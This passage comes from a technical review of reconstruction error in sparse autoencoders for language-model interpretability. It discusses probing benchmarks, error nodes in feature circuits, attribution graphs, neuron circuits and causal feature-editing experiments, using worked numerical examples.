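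Kantamneni and colleagues found some indirect evidence that lost information matters. SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while dictionary size made little difference. This would be expected if sparser SAEs leave more useful information in the error, although a low L0 can also make SAE directions mix several features. They also compared eight SAE designs and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in the newer ones, even though these generally reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity. That comparison may have been too noisy to detect a moderate effect, although Chanin found this kind of probing test more reliable than the other SAE metrics in the audit.

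In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels explain that they had expected SAE probes to lose to ordinary probes when data were plentiful, because SAEs discard information, but had hoped that sparsity would outweigh this loss in harder conditions. In their paper, they add that even the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing. A reader commenting on the post gives reasons why an ideal SAE with no error might still lose. For example, a concept may consist of many elementary features, and a probe limited to 16 of them would miss the rest.

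The same pattern occurs outside language models. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe on all 256 dimensions predicted errors in reconstructed particle directions with an AUC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the validation tests for this task. The probe had labels and could combine every dimension, so its advantage is weak evidence about the SAE's reconstruction error.

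### Results in favour of SAE probes

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found that classifiers on SAE features could outperform those on the residual stream. Their SAE classifiers used the whole dictionary, combined features across tokens, and recorded only whether each feature was active. Kantamneni and colleagues object that the residual-stream probes in that comparison used a single token. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also found that SAE-based probes beat probes on raw activations when little computation is available for monitoring. When more is available, it recommends asking the model a question about the text and probing the resulting activations.

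*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) applies a learned linear transformation before choosing features, and uses the same directions to detect features and to reconstruct activations. On the probing tasks in *SAEBench*, its features beat both existing SAEs and raw activations. But the probes on raw activations could use at most 32 coordinates, which made them a much weaker baseline than a full linear probe. On the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, the new SAEs improved only marginally on older ones.

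### Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Peng and colleagues argue for using SAEs for discovery by distinguishing it from detection. In a detection task, the researcher already knows the concept and usually has labelled examples, so a supervised probe is the natural tool. The other large evaluation they discuss, by Wu and others, also tested detection, and four simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting 500 specified concepts. In a discovery task, the researcher is looking for the concepts themselves, such as the properties of a headline that predict how many people click on it, and a probe cannot suggest ones that nobody has thought of.

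Both probing studies give some support to this view. Smith and colleagues found an SAE feature for question marks, which led them to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions, and they corrected the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified ungrammatical sentences wrongly labelled as correct in a well-known data set. They later found the same errors with ordinary logistic regression, but say that SAEs made the work considerably easier. They also doubt that their regression method would find a misleading pattern that was only the second or third most important.

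Marks, first author on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objects on different grounds that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable features with nothing missing, probes on a few of those features might not generalise much better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers benefit from a small set of sensible concepts, not whether SAEs are complete. Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance from SAEs, but that a large gap implies they failed to find the right concepts. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind lowered the priority of SAE research after these and other negative results.

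The reply about discovery weakens the case against SAEs as a tool, but their reconstructions are still incomplete. A list of SAE features can suggest useful hypotheses even if it omits many concepts. However, a concept's absence from the list does not show that the model lacks it, because the concept may be in the error or spread across several features.

### Information that a model does not use

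A probe can show that a vector contains information, but not that later layers use it. A good probe's direction can also work poorly for interventions. In the example with the activation (c + n, n), the best probe has weights (1, −1), but the concept lies along (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction to the activation therefore also changes the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept gives (1, 0) if n averages out. A commenter in the discussion of the DeepMind results reports a similar pattern in 2023 experiments, where directions from linear probes classified well but worked badly for steering and ablation, while differences between averages worked for both.

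Hua tried to steer a model with the truth probes, aiming to make it more or less likely to continue with "True" after prompts ending in "This statement is:". The direction from the probe on the error steered less well than the others. This suggests that readable information in the error may have less effect on the output, but the evidence is weak because the probes were trained with the poorly tuned optimiser.

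Probes can also do well on activations that have lost information the model uses to predict text. Noroozi and colleagues kept only 1,536 of the 2,304 directions in Gemma 2 2B's activations, choosing those along which a small change has the largest average effect on the final layer. Probes limited to a few coordinates did at least as well on these reduced activations as on the full ones. But when the researchers put the reduced activations back into the model, without any SAE, the loss recovered was only 95% at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20.

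## Circuits that treat the error as a node

Unlike probing, which starts from a labelled concept, circuit analysis starts from the model's behaviour. It looks for a small set of components, called a circuit, that accounts for how the model performs one task, and it traces how these components influence each other. SAE features alone do not add up to the activation, so a circuit made of them also has to handle the reconstruction error. Marks and colleagues give the error its own node in the graph of components, which lets them measure how much the model's performance on the task depends on it.

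### From features to a graph

"Sparse Feature Circuits" (Marks et al., 2024) uses 19 SAEs trained on the six-layer model Pythia-70M: one for the token embeddings and three for each layer (attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream). It rewrites each activation x during the model's run as Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x), where fᵢ(x) is the coefficient of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a bias and ε(x) is the error vector. This leaves the model's output unchanged but lets an experimenter set each coefficient and error vector separately. Each coefficient and each error vector at each token position becomes a possible node in the circuit.

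The importance of a node a is its indirect effect on some output measure m. As in the earlier example of "The teacher" and "The teachers", the experimenter copies the node's value from one input (the patch input) into the run on the other (the clean input) and records the change in m:

IE(a) = m(clean, with a set to its patch value) − m(clean)

Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for each node. The L0 values that Marks and colleagues report for their SAEs add up to about 1,900 active features per token, so they estimate the effects from gradients instead:

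IE(a) ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean)

If a coefficient rises from 0.5 to 2.5 between the two inputs, and m grows by 0.3 per unit of the coefficient, the estimated effect is 0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all nodes at once. The formula assumes the gradient stays the same between the two values. It doesn't in the first feed-forward block and the early residual stream, and the estimates there are too low. Marks and colleagues therefore average the gradient over ten points between the two values, a method called integrated gradients.

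The procedure holds the error constant while it computes the gradients for the features. Otherwise, because ε(x) is x minus x̂, raising a coefficient would increase x̂ and lower ε(x) by the same amount. The sum would stay at x, and every SAE feature would appear to have no effect.

If g is the gradient of m with respect to the activation, an SAE feature's gradient is g · vᵢ, and the error's gradient is g. The estimated effect of an error node is therefore g · (ε_patch − ε_clean), a single number for a vector that has 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M. Large effects within the error can cancel in this number. If one component of the error raises m by 2.0 and another lowers it by 1.9, the node's effect is only 0.1.

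Marks and colleagues average the effects over many pairs of inputs and drop every node whose effect is below a threshold. They select edges similarly, by estimating how much one node changes m through another. Error nodes can have incoming as well as outgoing edges, since earlier features influence the error at later layers.

### Subject-verb agreement

The main test is whether a model chooses the verb form that agrees with the subject, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have". To score a circuit C, the experimenter replaces every node outside it with its average over the data set and measures m. The faithfulness of the circuit is

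(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with all nodes at their averages. If m is 3.0 for the full model, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 2.3 for C, the faithfulness is 2.1/2.8, or 0.75. The averages still contain whatever all the sentences have in common, so the score concerns only what differs between them. Marks and colleagues scored only the later two thirds of each circuit, because early nodes respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

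In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance. When the nodes were neurons, it took about 1,500 to account for half. In Gemma 2 2B, the numbers were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. But some of the nodes in these small circuits are error nodes, and each is an entire vector, so the comparison with single neurons is unfair. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated it without the error nodes. Removing the errors of the residual stream SAEs severely disrupted the model and limited the performance that a circuit of any size could reach. Removing the attention and feed-forward errors did less harm.

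The share of variance left in the errors doesn't explain this difference. Marks and colleagues report that the errors account for 1 to 15% of the variance across their SAEs, and the attention SAEs leave about as much unexplained as the residual stream SAEs, or slightly more. But substituting a single attention reconstruction raises the model's loss by 0.01 to 0.05, while a residual stream reconstruction raises it by 0.24 to 0.58. Later layers can still read the other terms of the residual stream when the error of one attention output is missing, but they have no such alternative when the error of the residual stream itself is missing.

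A second test by Marks and colleagues showed that the model's performance depends on the features and not on the errors alone. They kept the rest of the model and replaced only the circuit's own nodes with their averages. Removing a few nodes this way eliminated the model's performance on the task, even when they left all the SAE errors in place. With neurons, the same effect required removing hundreds in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma 2 2B.

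Both findings can hold because a model's components do not contribute independently. Suppose the features and the errors each supply 2 units of evidence for the plural, and a later layer passes on only the amount above 2. The output is 2 when both are present and zero when either is missing. Each therefore appears responsible for 100% of the performance, so we can't assign the features a share of it. The findings support the claim that certain SAE features are necessary for the task, but not that they are sufficient.

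The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail are also less complete than those that reach high faithfulness. To limit the number of nodes, they chose a circuit of 86 nodes for Pythia-70M and one of 223 for Gemma 2 2B. Each has a faithfulness of 0.21, which means that its nodes recover only about a fifth of the model's performance. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause, and the model moves the subject's number past the clause to where the verb is due. This explanation is plausible, and more than 85% of the features in the Pythia circuit reappear in the one for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars".

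### Error nodes can reward a worse dictionary

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that error nodes create a bad incentive. A worse SAE leaves more of the activation in its error, but the error still counts as one node, so the worse SAE can reach the same faithfulness with fewer nodes. In the extreme case, an SAE with no active features leaves everything except a constant in the error. A circuit with one error node per activation would then be perfectly faithful without explaining anything.

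The report's alternative is to leave out the error nodes and use fewer SAEs, so that less reconstruction error accumulates. It places four residual stream SAEs about ten layers apart in Gemma 9B. It then trains a mask that keeps or removes each feature, instead of scoring features one at a time. Training adjusts the mask until the circuit's preference for the correct answer matches the full model's. One of the resulting circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features and no error nodes.

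In one task, the model sees a Python dictionary of names and ages and must predict what happens when the program looks up a name. If the name isn't in the dictionary, the correct continuation is an error message. The circuit relied heavily on features that detect repeated tokens, whether or not the repeated token is a key. This suggested that swapping the names and ages would fool the model, because the name would still appear in the dictionary, but not as a key. As predicted, the full, unaltered model then gave 66% probability to the start of an age and only 8% to the error message.

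This is good evidence that the features matter. When the researchers removed the features of an agreement circuit from the full model, performance fell to chance. That is evidence against the possibility that the mask, which is trained to reproduce the model's answers, selects features that work well together but that the model doesn't rely on. With only four SAEs, however, the circuit can show which information the model carries at four points, but not where or how the model computes it.

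### Removing the errors and restoring the features

Taras Kutsyk examined what the error nodes contribute to subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B, in the same project as Hua's probing experiments (*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*). The task uses prompts like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next word should be a verb such as "go". In the circuit that Marks and colleagues had found for this task, the most important error nodes are at the last token, here "hate". They form a long chain through the layers and connect more strongly to each other than to the SAE features around them.

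Hua found a problem with the faithfulness score, which Kutsyk had computed for each prompt and then averaged. When the model barely prefers the correct verb, the denominator is close to zero and the score can be huge. If m is 0.5 for the full model, 0.4 for the empty circuit and 1.0 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 6. If nine other prompts each score 0.3, this one raises the average to 0.87. Kutsyk therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model clearly preferred the correct verb. For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, average faithfulness dropped from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

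Marks and colleagues' formula averages m over the prompts before dividing, so one small denominator cannot distort it in this way. It can still hide the fact that a circuit works only half the time. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* found that the score for a well-known circuit, which completes sentences with one of two names, also depended on the order of the names in the prompt and on the number of prompts used to compute the averages.

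On the filtered prompts, Kutsyk replaced the residual stream errors at the last token with their averages, except in the final two of the model's 26 layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. He then kept the errors at their averages but restored selected SAE features to their values in the undisturbed model. If the errors matter because later features depend on them, restoring those features should raise faithfulness again.

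Restoring about 25 of the most important features at layers 18 and 19 repaired most of the damage, raising faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the variant of the experiment. Restoring only the feature that Kutsyk had expected to be responsible, one for plural subjects at layer 18, was not enough. Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 alone had little effect.

The errors therefore affect this task largely through SAE features that a person can inspect. This makes the drop to 0.13 less of a problem for feature circuits than it appears, but it doesn't show what the errors contain. The restored features may already encode the subject's number by layer 18, in which case setting them to the correct values would repair the output regardless of what the earlier errors represented.

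In other experiments, removing the errors from a few neighbouring layers before layer 10 left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1, while removing them from layers 11 to 18 together reduced it to about 0.3. Over ranges of eight layers, removing errors also did more harm than removing SAE features with a larger total estimated effect. Kutsyk considers this comparison noisy, partly because a model's remaining components can compensate for a missing one.

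When no features were restored, faithfulness fell more steeply if Kutsyk replaced the errors with zeros rather than averages. This suggests that the errors contain information common to all the sentences, which the averages preserve. Yet restoring features worked better after zeroing, and reached a faithfulness of 1.0 with 100 features at layers 16 to 19. Kutsyk had expected the opposite, because zeros disturb the model more than averages do.

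### Features computed across several layers

Kutsyk favors the explanation that the model builds some features in stages. An SAE at one layer takes only that layer's activation as input. Suppose three successive blocks add the vectors (1, 2), (1, −1) and (1, −1) to the residual stream, so the running sums are (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0). If the plural-subject feature lies along the first axis, only the last sum represents it cleanly. The earlier sums are intermediate results that may not correspond to any property of the text, and an SAE at those layers might leave them in its error. Anthropic's interpretability team calls this cross-layer superposition.

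The hypothesis would explain why the error nodes form a chain and why restoring features at the end of the chain helps so much. However, Shi and colleagues point out that structure spread over several layers need not cause an error at any one layer. In the example, (1, 2) is a direction in the activation at its own layer, so an SAE could learn it. The hypothesis must also explain why the SAE does not, for example because the intermediate results are too weak or too rare to be worth an active feature.

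Independent evidence for features of this kind is also ambiguous. Anthropic trained crosscoders, dictionaries whose features read from and write to several layers at once. Many of the features were substantially present at most layers, and their directions changed gradually. We would expect this if a model builds features in stages, but also if it completes a feature at one layer and amplifies it at the next. Kutsyk and Hua tried to use crosscoders to test the idea on agreement, but too many of their crosscoders' features were inactive.

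There are at least three rival explanations. The errors may contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed. Kutsyk does not rule this out, but he finds it odd that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss features for something as common as verb agreement. The errors may instead contain older versions of the same mechanism, which the model learned early in training and never lost. But removing the errors does more damage than one would expect if they held only a backup.

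A reader of the post proposed a third explanation, that the errors contain nothing specific to agreement and replacing them damages the task because it produces activations unlike any that the later layers normally receive. Kutsyk replied that copying the errors from a sentence with the other grammatical number shifts the model's preference towards the other verb. The errors must therefore hold information about the particular sentence, although unusual activations could still account for some of the damage. The reader also suggested splitting the errors into the linear and nonlinear parts described by Engels and colleagues and testing each separately. This would help decide between the explanations, because features missing from a dictionary should mostly produce linear error.

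### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs handle the error differently. In an SAE circuit, one feature often influences another through a feed-forward block, whose nonlinear computation the SAEs do not describe. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace these blocks with transcoders, which use sparse features to predict a block's output from its input. Each feature in their cross-layer transcoders reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and all later ones.

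Replacing a model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders produces a "replacement model". For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder tested had 10 million features, and the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because it used only prompts on which the original model predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, as they do when several SAEs are used at once.

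A local replacement model corrects the replacement model for a single prompt by adding the missing part of each block's output back as a constant. It also takes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the normalisation divisors from the original model and holds both fixed. With these changes, it reproduces the original output exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. Each edge in the graph is the source feature's coefficient times a fixed weight, and the edges that enter a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

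The constants are the error nodes of these graphs. They have edges to later features and to the output but, unlike the error nodes of Marks and colleagues, no incoming edges. A path traced backwards from the output therefore ends either at a word in the prompt or at an error node. The open-source library *circuit-tracer*, which builds such graphs for models with trained transcoders, includes the same error nodes.

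To measure how much of a graph the errors account for, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. With these numbers in a matrix A, the total influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They derive two scores from this. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt without meeting an error. They compared cross-layer transcoders with ordinary ones, which each describe a single layer, at 10 million features in total:

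| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |

The cross-layer design barely improves completeness but greatly improves the replacement score. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because shorter paths have fewer chances to meet an error, and a simple calculation supports them. If 80% of the input to every node comes from features or prompt tokens, the share of n-step path weight that avoids errors is 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.64 for two steps and 0.41 for four. The same calculation with the completeness scores and path lengths in the table gives 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.40 for the others, close to the measured replacement scores. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from shorter paths rather than smaller errors.

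Shorter paths are easier to read but may be less accurate. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, the ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features at the first layer. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does the same, the shorter graph leaves out part of the mechanism, despite its better score.

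The scores are for the full graphs, which are too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove nodes with little influence and count them as errors when they recompute the scores. In one example, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept by the default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes. Removing nodes therefore adds to the loss from the transcoder itself.

On some prompts, there are too many error nodes to trace the model's behavior. In one example, a user asked for a program that steals passwords, using scrambled letters and random capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had probably seen little text of this kind in training. Someone checking a model's safety would most want an explanation for unusual prompts like this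 one.

### Three quantities called dark matter

Researchers use the term "dark matter" for several kinds of unexplained remainder. Shi and colleagues distinguish three, and warn against comparing them because each is a share of something different:

| Unexplained share | Share of what? | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Variation in the activations or block outputs | 11.5% for the 18-layer model's transcoder |
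| Influence through errors | Weighted paths from the prompt to the output | 39% for the same transcoder |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Prompts that the researchers tried | About three quarters for Claude 3.5 Haiku |

The first two rows describe the same transcoder on the same model. Its completeness score gives a third figure, 20%, and the replacement model's share of mismatched tokens gives a fourth, 50%. None of these four figures is the single correct measure of how much of the model is unexplained.

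A component of an activation can have a large effect on the model's output even if it accounts for little of the variance. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and others, who split the vectors for concepts into two parts. One part contained up to 16 directions to which the model's output is especially sensitive, and typically held 6 to 7% of the variance. Exchanging this part between two concepts put the second concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Exchanging the remaining part, which held over 90% of the variance, did so in 5% of trials.

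Influence through errors does not measure how much of the output would disappear without them. The calculation uses absolute values, so if one error raises a feature by 5 and another lowers it by 5, both count in full even though their effects cancel. The share of influence through errors also grows with the number of steps. If 20% of each node's input comes from errors, that share is 20% after one step and 67% after five.

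The share of explained prompts depends on human judgment, as the Claude 3.5 Haiku researchers acknowledge, and on the prompts they chose. A prompt can also go unexplained for reasons unrelated to the error. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active after the letter of the correct option, but it did not show how the model had recognised that option. The model makes this choice through its attention patterns, which the method freezes and does not explain. Because the frozen patterns reproduce the model's behaviour exactly, this gap does not appear in any error node.

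Even within the first category, values depend on the dictionary. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet that explain at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35%. For SAEs with n features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted an FVU of

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

This gives 0.31 for 16,384 features and 0.22 for about a million. The constant 0.186 is an extrapolation to an unlimited dictionary, so it does not measure how much of the model's behaviour would remain unexplained.

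### Circuits of neurons

Building circuits from neurons instead of SAE features avoids the error altogether. The neurons of a feed-forward block are the numbers it computes after its nonlinearity. The block's output is an exact weighted sum of them, so the full set of neurons leaves nothing out. Researchers turned to SAEs partly because neuron circuits seemed far too large, as in the comparison of 100 nodes with 1,500 neurons.

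Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace much of that difference to two choices in the earlier comparisons. One was to treat the coordinates of the block's output as "neurons". These coordinates have no special status, like those of the residual stream, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron inside the block separately but not on each output coordinate. On Llama 3.1 8B, switching to the neuron activations inside the block made the agreement circuits about 100 times smaller.

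The other was using integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which computes gradients as though the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity were constants. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients. They used this simplified model only to choose the neurons and ran the faithfulness tests on the original model.

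With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness on the same four agreement tasks, and replacing those neurons with their average values removed almost all of the model's performance. This matched circuits of SAE features for the same blocks, even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the result. Arora and colleagues also studied a task in which the model must name the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as from city to state, and could change the answer by altering them.

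These circuits have no reconstruction error, but they are incomplete explanations. They select only among feed-forward neurons and leave the attention layers unchanged, so they don't include the step that moves the subject's number to the verb. A small circuit is also useful only if a person can understand its parts. In the study by Marks and colleagues, human raters scored the interpretability of SAE features from an agreement circuit at 62 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for neurons. But those neurons included output coordinates of the kind that Arora and colleagues reject, so the score of 30 may be too low for true neurons.

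Ameisen and colleagues found a less favourable result for neurons when they kept only the strongly active ones, which are easier to interpret, and set the rest to zero. At every threshold they tried, transcoder features gave a better combination of interpretability, sparsity and accuracy. Discarding the weakly active neurons also brings back an error, because the remaining ones no longer add up to the block's output. Neurons therefore avoid the error only if the description keeps all of them, including those nobody can interpret. For subject-verb agreement, at least, the model's behaviour depends on few enough neurons that a researcher could examine each one.

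## Changing a feature while the error stays fixed

Researchers usually test whether an SAE feature matters to a model by changing the feature's coefficient and recording the effect on the output. Because the SAE describes only part of the activation, they also have to decide what to do with the error during the test, and this choice can change the result.

### Two ways to edit a feature

The two edits described earlier differ only in whether the error stays in the activation. A reconstruction edit replaces x with x̂ + (fⱼ′ − fⱼ)vⱼ, and an error-preserving edit replaces it with x + (fⱼ′ − fⱼ)vⱼ. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which edits features in an image model, uses the error-preserving form so that the SAE's own errors don't affect the result. It multiplies the coefficient fⱼ by γ, which adds (γ − 1)fⱼvⱼ to the activation. A γ of zero removes the feature, and a negative γ makes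 the coefficient negative, which a ReLU encoder cannot produce.

When an edit replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, a suitable baseline can separate the feature's effect from the damage done by the reconstruction. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets one feature of an image classifier to zero, decodes, and compares the result with a reconstruction that keeps every feature. If m is the output measure, the feature's effect is m(x̂) − m(x̂ − fⱼvⱼ), and the error is missing from both runs. Keeping the error in both runs gives m(x) − m(x − fⱼvⱼ) instead. The two effects would be equal if m were a linear function of the activation. In a real model they can differ, because the effect of removing a feature depends on what else the activation contains.

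### When the error holds part of the same fact

Suppose a model represents the fact that a sentence's subject is plural with strength 3 along a direction v. The SAE has a feature with this direction but gives it a coefficient of only 2, so the error contains the remaining 1. The output is the model's preference for a plural verb, and it depends on the total strength s that reaches the later layers. The table shows three ways in which it might do so:

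| Output | Untouched (s = 3) | Feature zeroed, error kept (s = 1) | Reconstruction (s = 2) | Reconstruction, feature zeroed (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: s | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Saturating: 3 × min(s, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Threshold: 3 × max(0, s − 2) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the fact completely lowers the output from 3 to 0 in every row, so the model's true reliance on it is 3. Zeroing the feature with the error in place lowers the output by 2, 0 and 3. In the proportional case, the test understates the model's reliance by a third. In the saturating case, the copy in the error is enough to produce the full output, so the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the subject's number at all.

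The reconstruction edit has effects of 2, 3 and 0 when measured against the plain reconstruction. The 3 is the full reliance in the saturating case. The 0 comes from the threshold case, where deleting the error has already reduced the output to zero. Comparing the reconstruction edit with the untouched model gives 3 in every row, but only because this error contains nothing except the fact. If the error also contained an unrelated component that added 4 to the output, the comparison would give 7 as the feature's effect.

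The numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible. Shrinkage leaves part of a feature's own direction in the error, and classifiers can detect ordinary concepts in the errors of real SAEs.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of features is necessary for a task if the model fails without it, and sufficient if the model succeeds with it and little else. Zeroing a feature while keeping the error fixed tests only whether the feature is necessary. In the saturating case above, either the feature or the error is sufficient, so neither is necessary. The threshold case requires both, so neither is sufficient alone.

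Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, test both properties for whole reconstructions. Their task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". The output m is the log probability of the correct name minus that of the repeated name, averaged over many sentences. For sufficiency, they replace the activation with its reconstruction:

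sufficiency = m(x̂) / m(x)

For necessity, they remove everything the SAE describes except the average activation x̄, and keep the error:

necessity = 1 − |m(x̄ + ε(x)) − m(x̄)| / |m(x) − m(x̄)|

The untouched model has an m of about 3.3. If the average activation gave an m of 0.3, and the average plus the error gave 0.9, the necessity score would be 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8, because the error restores a fifth of the lost performance. The score would also be 0.8 if the error lowered m from 0.3 to −0.3, so a score below 1 does not by itself show that the error helps.

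They applied these tests to groups of attention heads that earlier research had identified as the circuit for this task. SAEs trained on activations from these sentences, with an L1 penalty, did well on both tests. SAEs trained on ordinary web text did not, probably because such sentences are rare there. Two SAEs with the same architecture can therefore differ in whether their reconstructions are adequate for a task.

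Makelov, Lange and Nanda's 2024 preprint of the same title also tests whether the interpretable features are sufficient. It subtracts from the activation every SAE feature without a clear interpretation and measures how well the model still does the task. The model often kept much of its performance, but the subtraction left the error in place, so some of that performance may have come from the error. Showing that the interpretable features are sufficient would require removing the error as well.

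### Control compared with a supervised dictionary

When an edit fails, the SAE may have the wrong features, or the model may represent the concept in a way that no small edit can change. To tell these explanations apart, Makelov and colleagues build a dictionary using labels. They label each sentence with three attributes: the correct name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The vector for the correct name "Mary" is the average activation over sentences where Mary is correct, minus the average over all sentences. They compute the vectors for the other attributes the same way.

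An activation is then roughly the overall average plus three of these vectors. To change the correct name from Mary to Mike, the experimenter subtracts Mary's vector from the activation and adds Mike's, which leaves the dictionary's error unchanged. The experimenter then compares this supervised edit with substituting the activation from a sentence that really has Mike in that role. In the preprint, the model predicted the same next token after both changes in more than 80% of cases. Small edits can therefore control the model on this task, and an SAE whose edits cannot do this is missing something.

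For an SAE, the experimenters choose at most k features to remove or add, so that the edited activation comes as close as possible to the one from the target sentence. They start from the original activation, error included. Starting from the reconstruction gave worse results. A successful edit could still be uninformative if it overwrote the whole activation, so they also measure what share of the reconstruction the removed features supplied:

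weight of feature i = fᵢvᵢ · (x̂ − b) / ‖x̂ − b‖²

These weights add up to 1. The measure guards against an SAE that has one feature for every combination of the two names and their order. Such an SAE would need about 100,000 features and could make any edit by swapping one feature for another. But the removed feature would have a weight of 1, so the edit would not show that the SAE had separated the attributes.

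The 2024 preprint tested only SAEs with an L1 penalty, and they fell short of the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the correct name, but this required changing more features. SAEs trained on web text often required changing 32 or more features for a measurable effect, and did about as well as task-trained SAEs with random, frozen decoder directions. The 2025 version adds Gated and TopK SAEs trained on the task's sentences. When one feature was removed and one added, these SAEs, especially TopK, were competitive with the supervised dictionary.

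The L1 design was therefore partly responsible for the poor control in the first version. But the good results come from SAEs trained on one kind of sentence, with three active features per activation for TopK. These results are weak evidence about public SAEs, which have to represent all kinds of text.

The preprint also gives an example of causally important information that an SAE fails to separate. At one attention head, the activations represent both the correct name and the repeated name, and removing either changes m by about 0.5. Over a wide range of training settings, the SAEs learned clear features for the correct names but few for the repeated names. The repeated-name vectors are slightly shorter, and when the researchers weakened the correct-name vectors in the activations, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated names. An experimenter who worked only with SAE features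 would have had few ways to change the repeated name at this head, although the model uses it about as much as the correct name.

### The error changes at the next layer

An error-preserving edit keeps the error fixed only at the edited layer. The activations at later layers change, so an SAE there has a new error. Researchers sometimes keep the old error at these layers too when they predict how one SAE's features affect the next SAE's. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures the consequences of this for TopK SAEs.

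Li took five public pairs of SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, each pair covering two successive layers. At 512 token positions, Li zeroed each active feature of the first SAE in turn, leaving that SAE's error in place. This changed which features the second SAE selected in 74 to 89% of cases. Multiplying a feature's coefficient by 0.9 instead changed the selection in 19 to 25% of cases. Such changes are common because the strongest unselected feature usually has a score just below the cutoff for selection.

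A feature's coefficient jumps between zero and about the cutoff when the feature enters or leaves the selection. When zeroing changed the selection, these jumps made up 73 to 84% of the squared change in the second SAE's coefficients. They made up only 5% for a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose coefficients rise smoothly from zero.

A standard attribution graph misses the jumps. It uses gradients to predict how each feature's score will change, and applies these changes only to the features that were already selected. Li's alternative, the margin graph, applies them to every feature and then selects the top k again:

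standard prediction = old coefficients + predicted changes for selected features

margin prediction = TopK(old scores + predicted changes)

Li divided the length of the prediction's error by the length of the true change in coefficients. On layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the median ratio was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 for the margin graph. The margin graph did better on all five pairs. Its prediction is exact if the layer between the two SAEs acts linearly along the edit.

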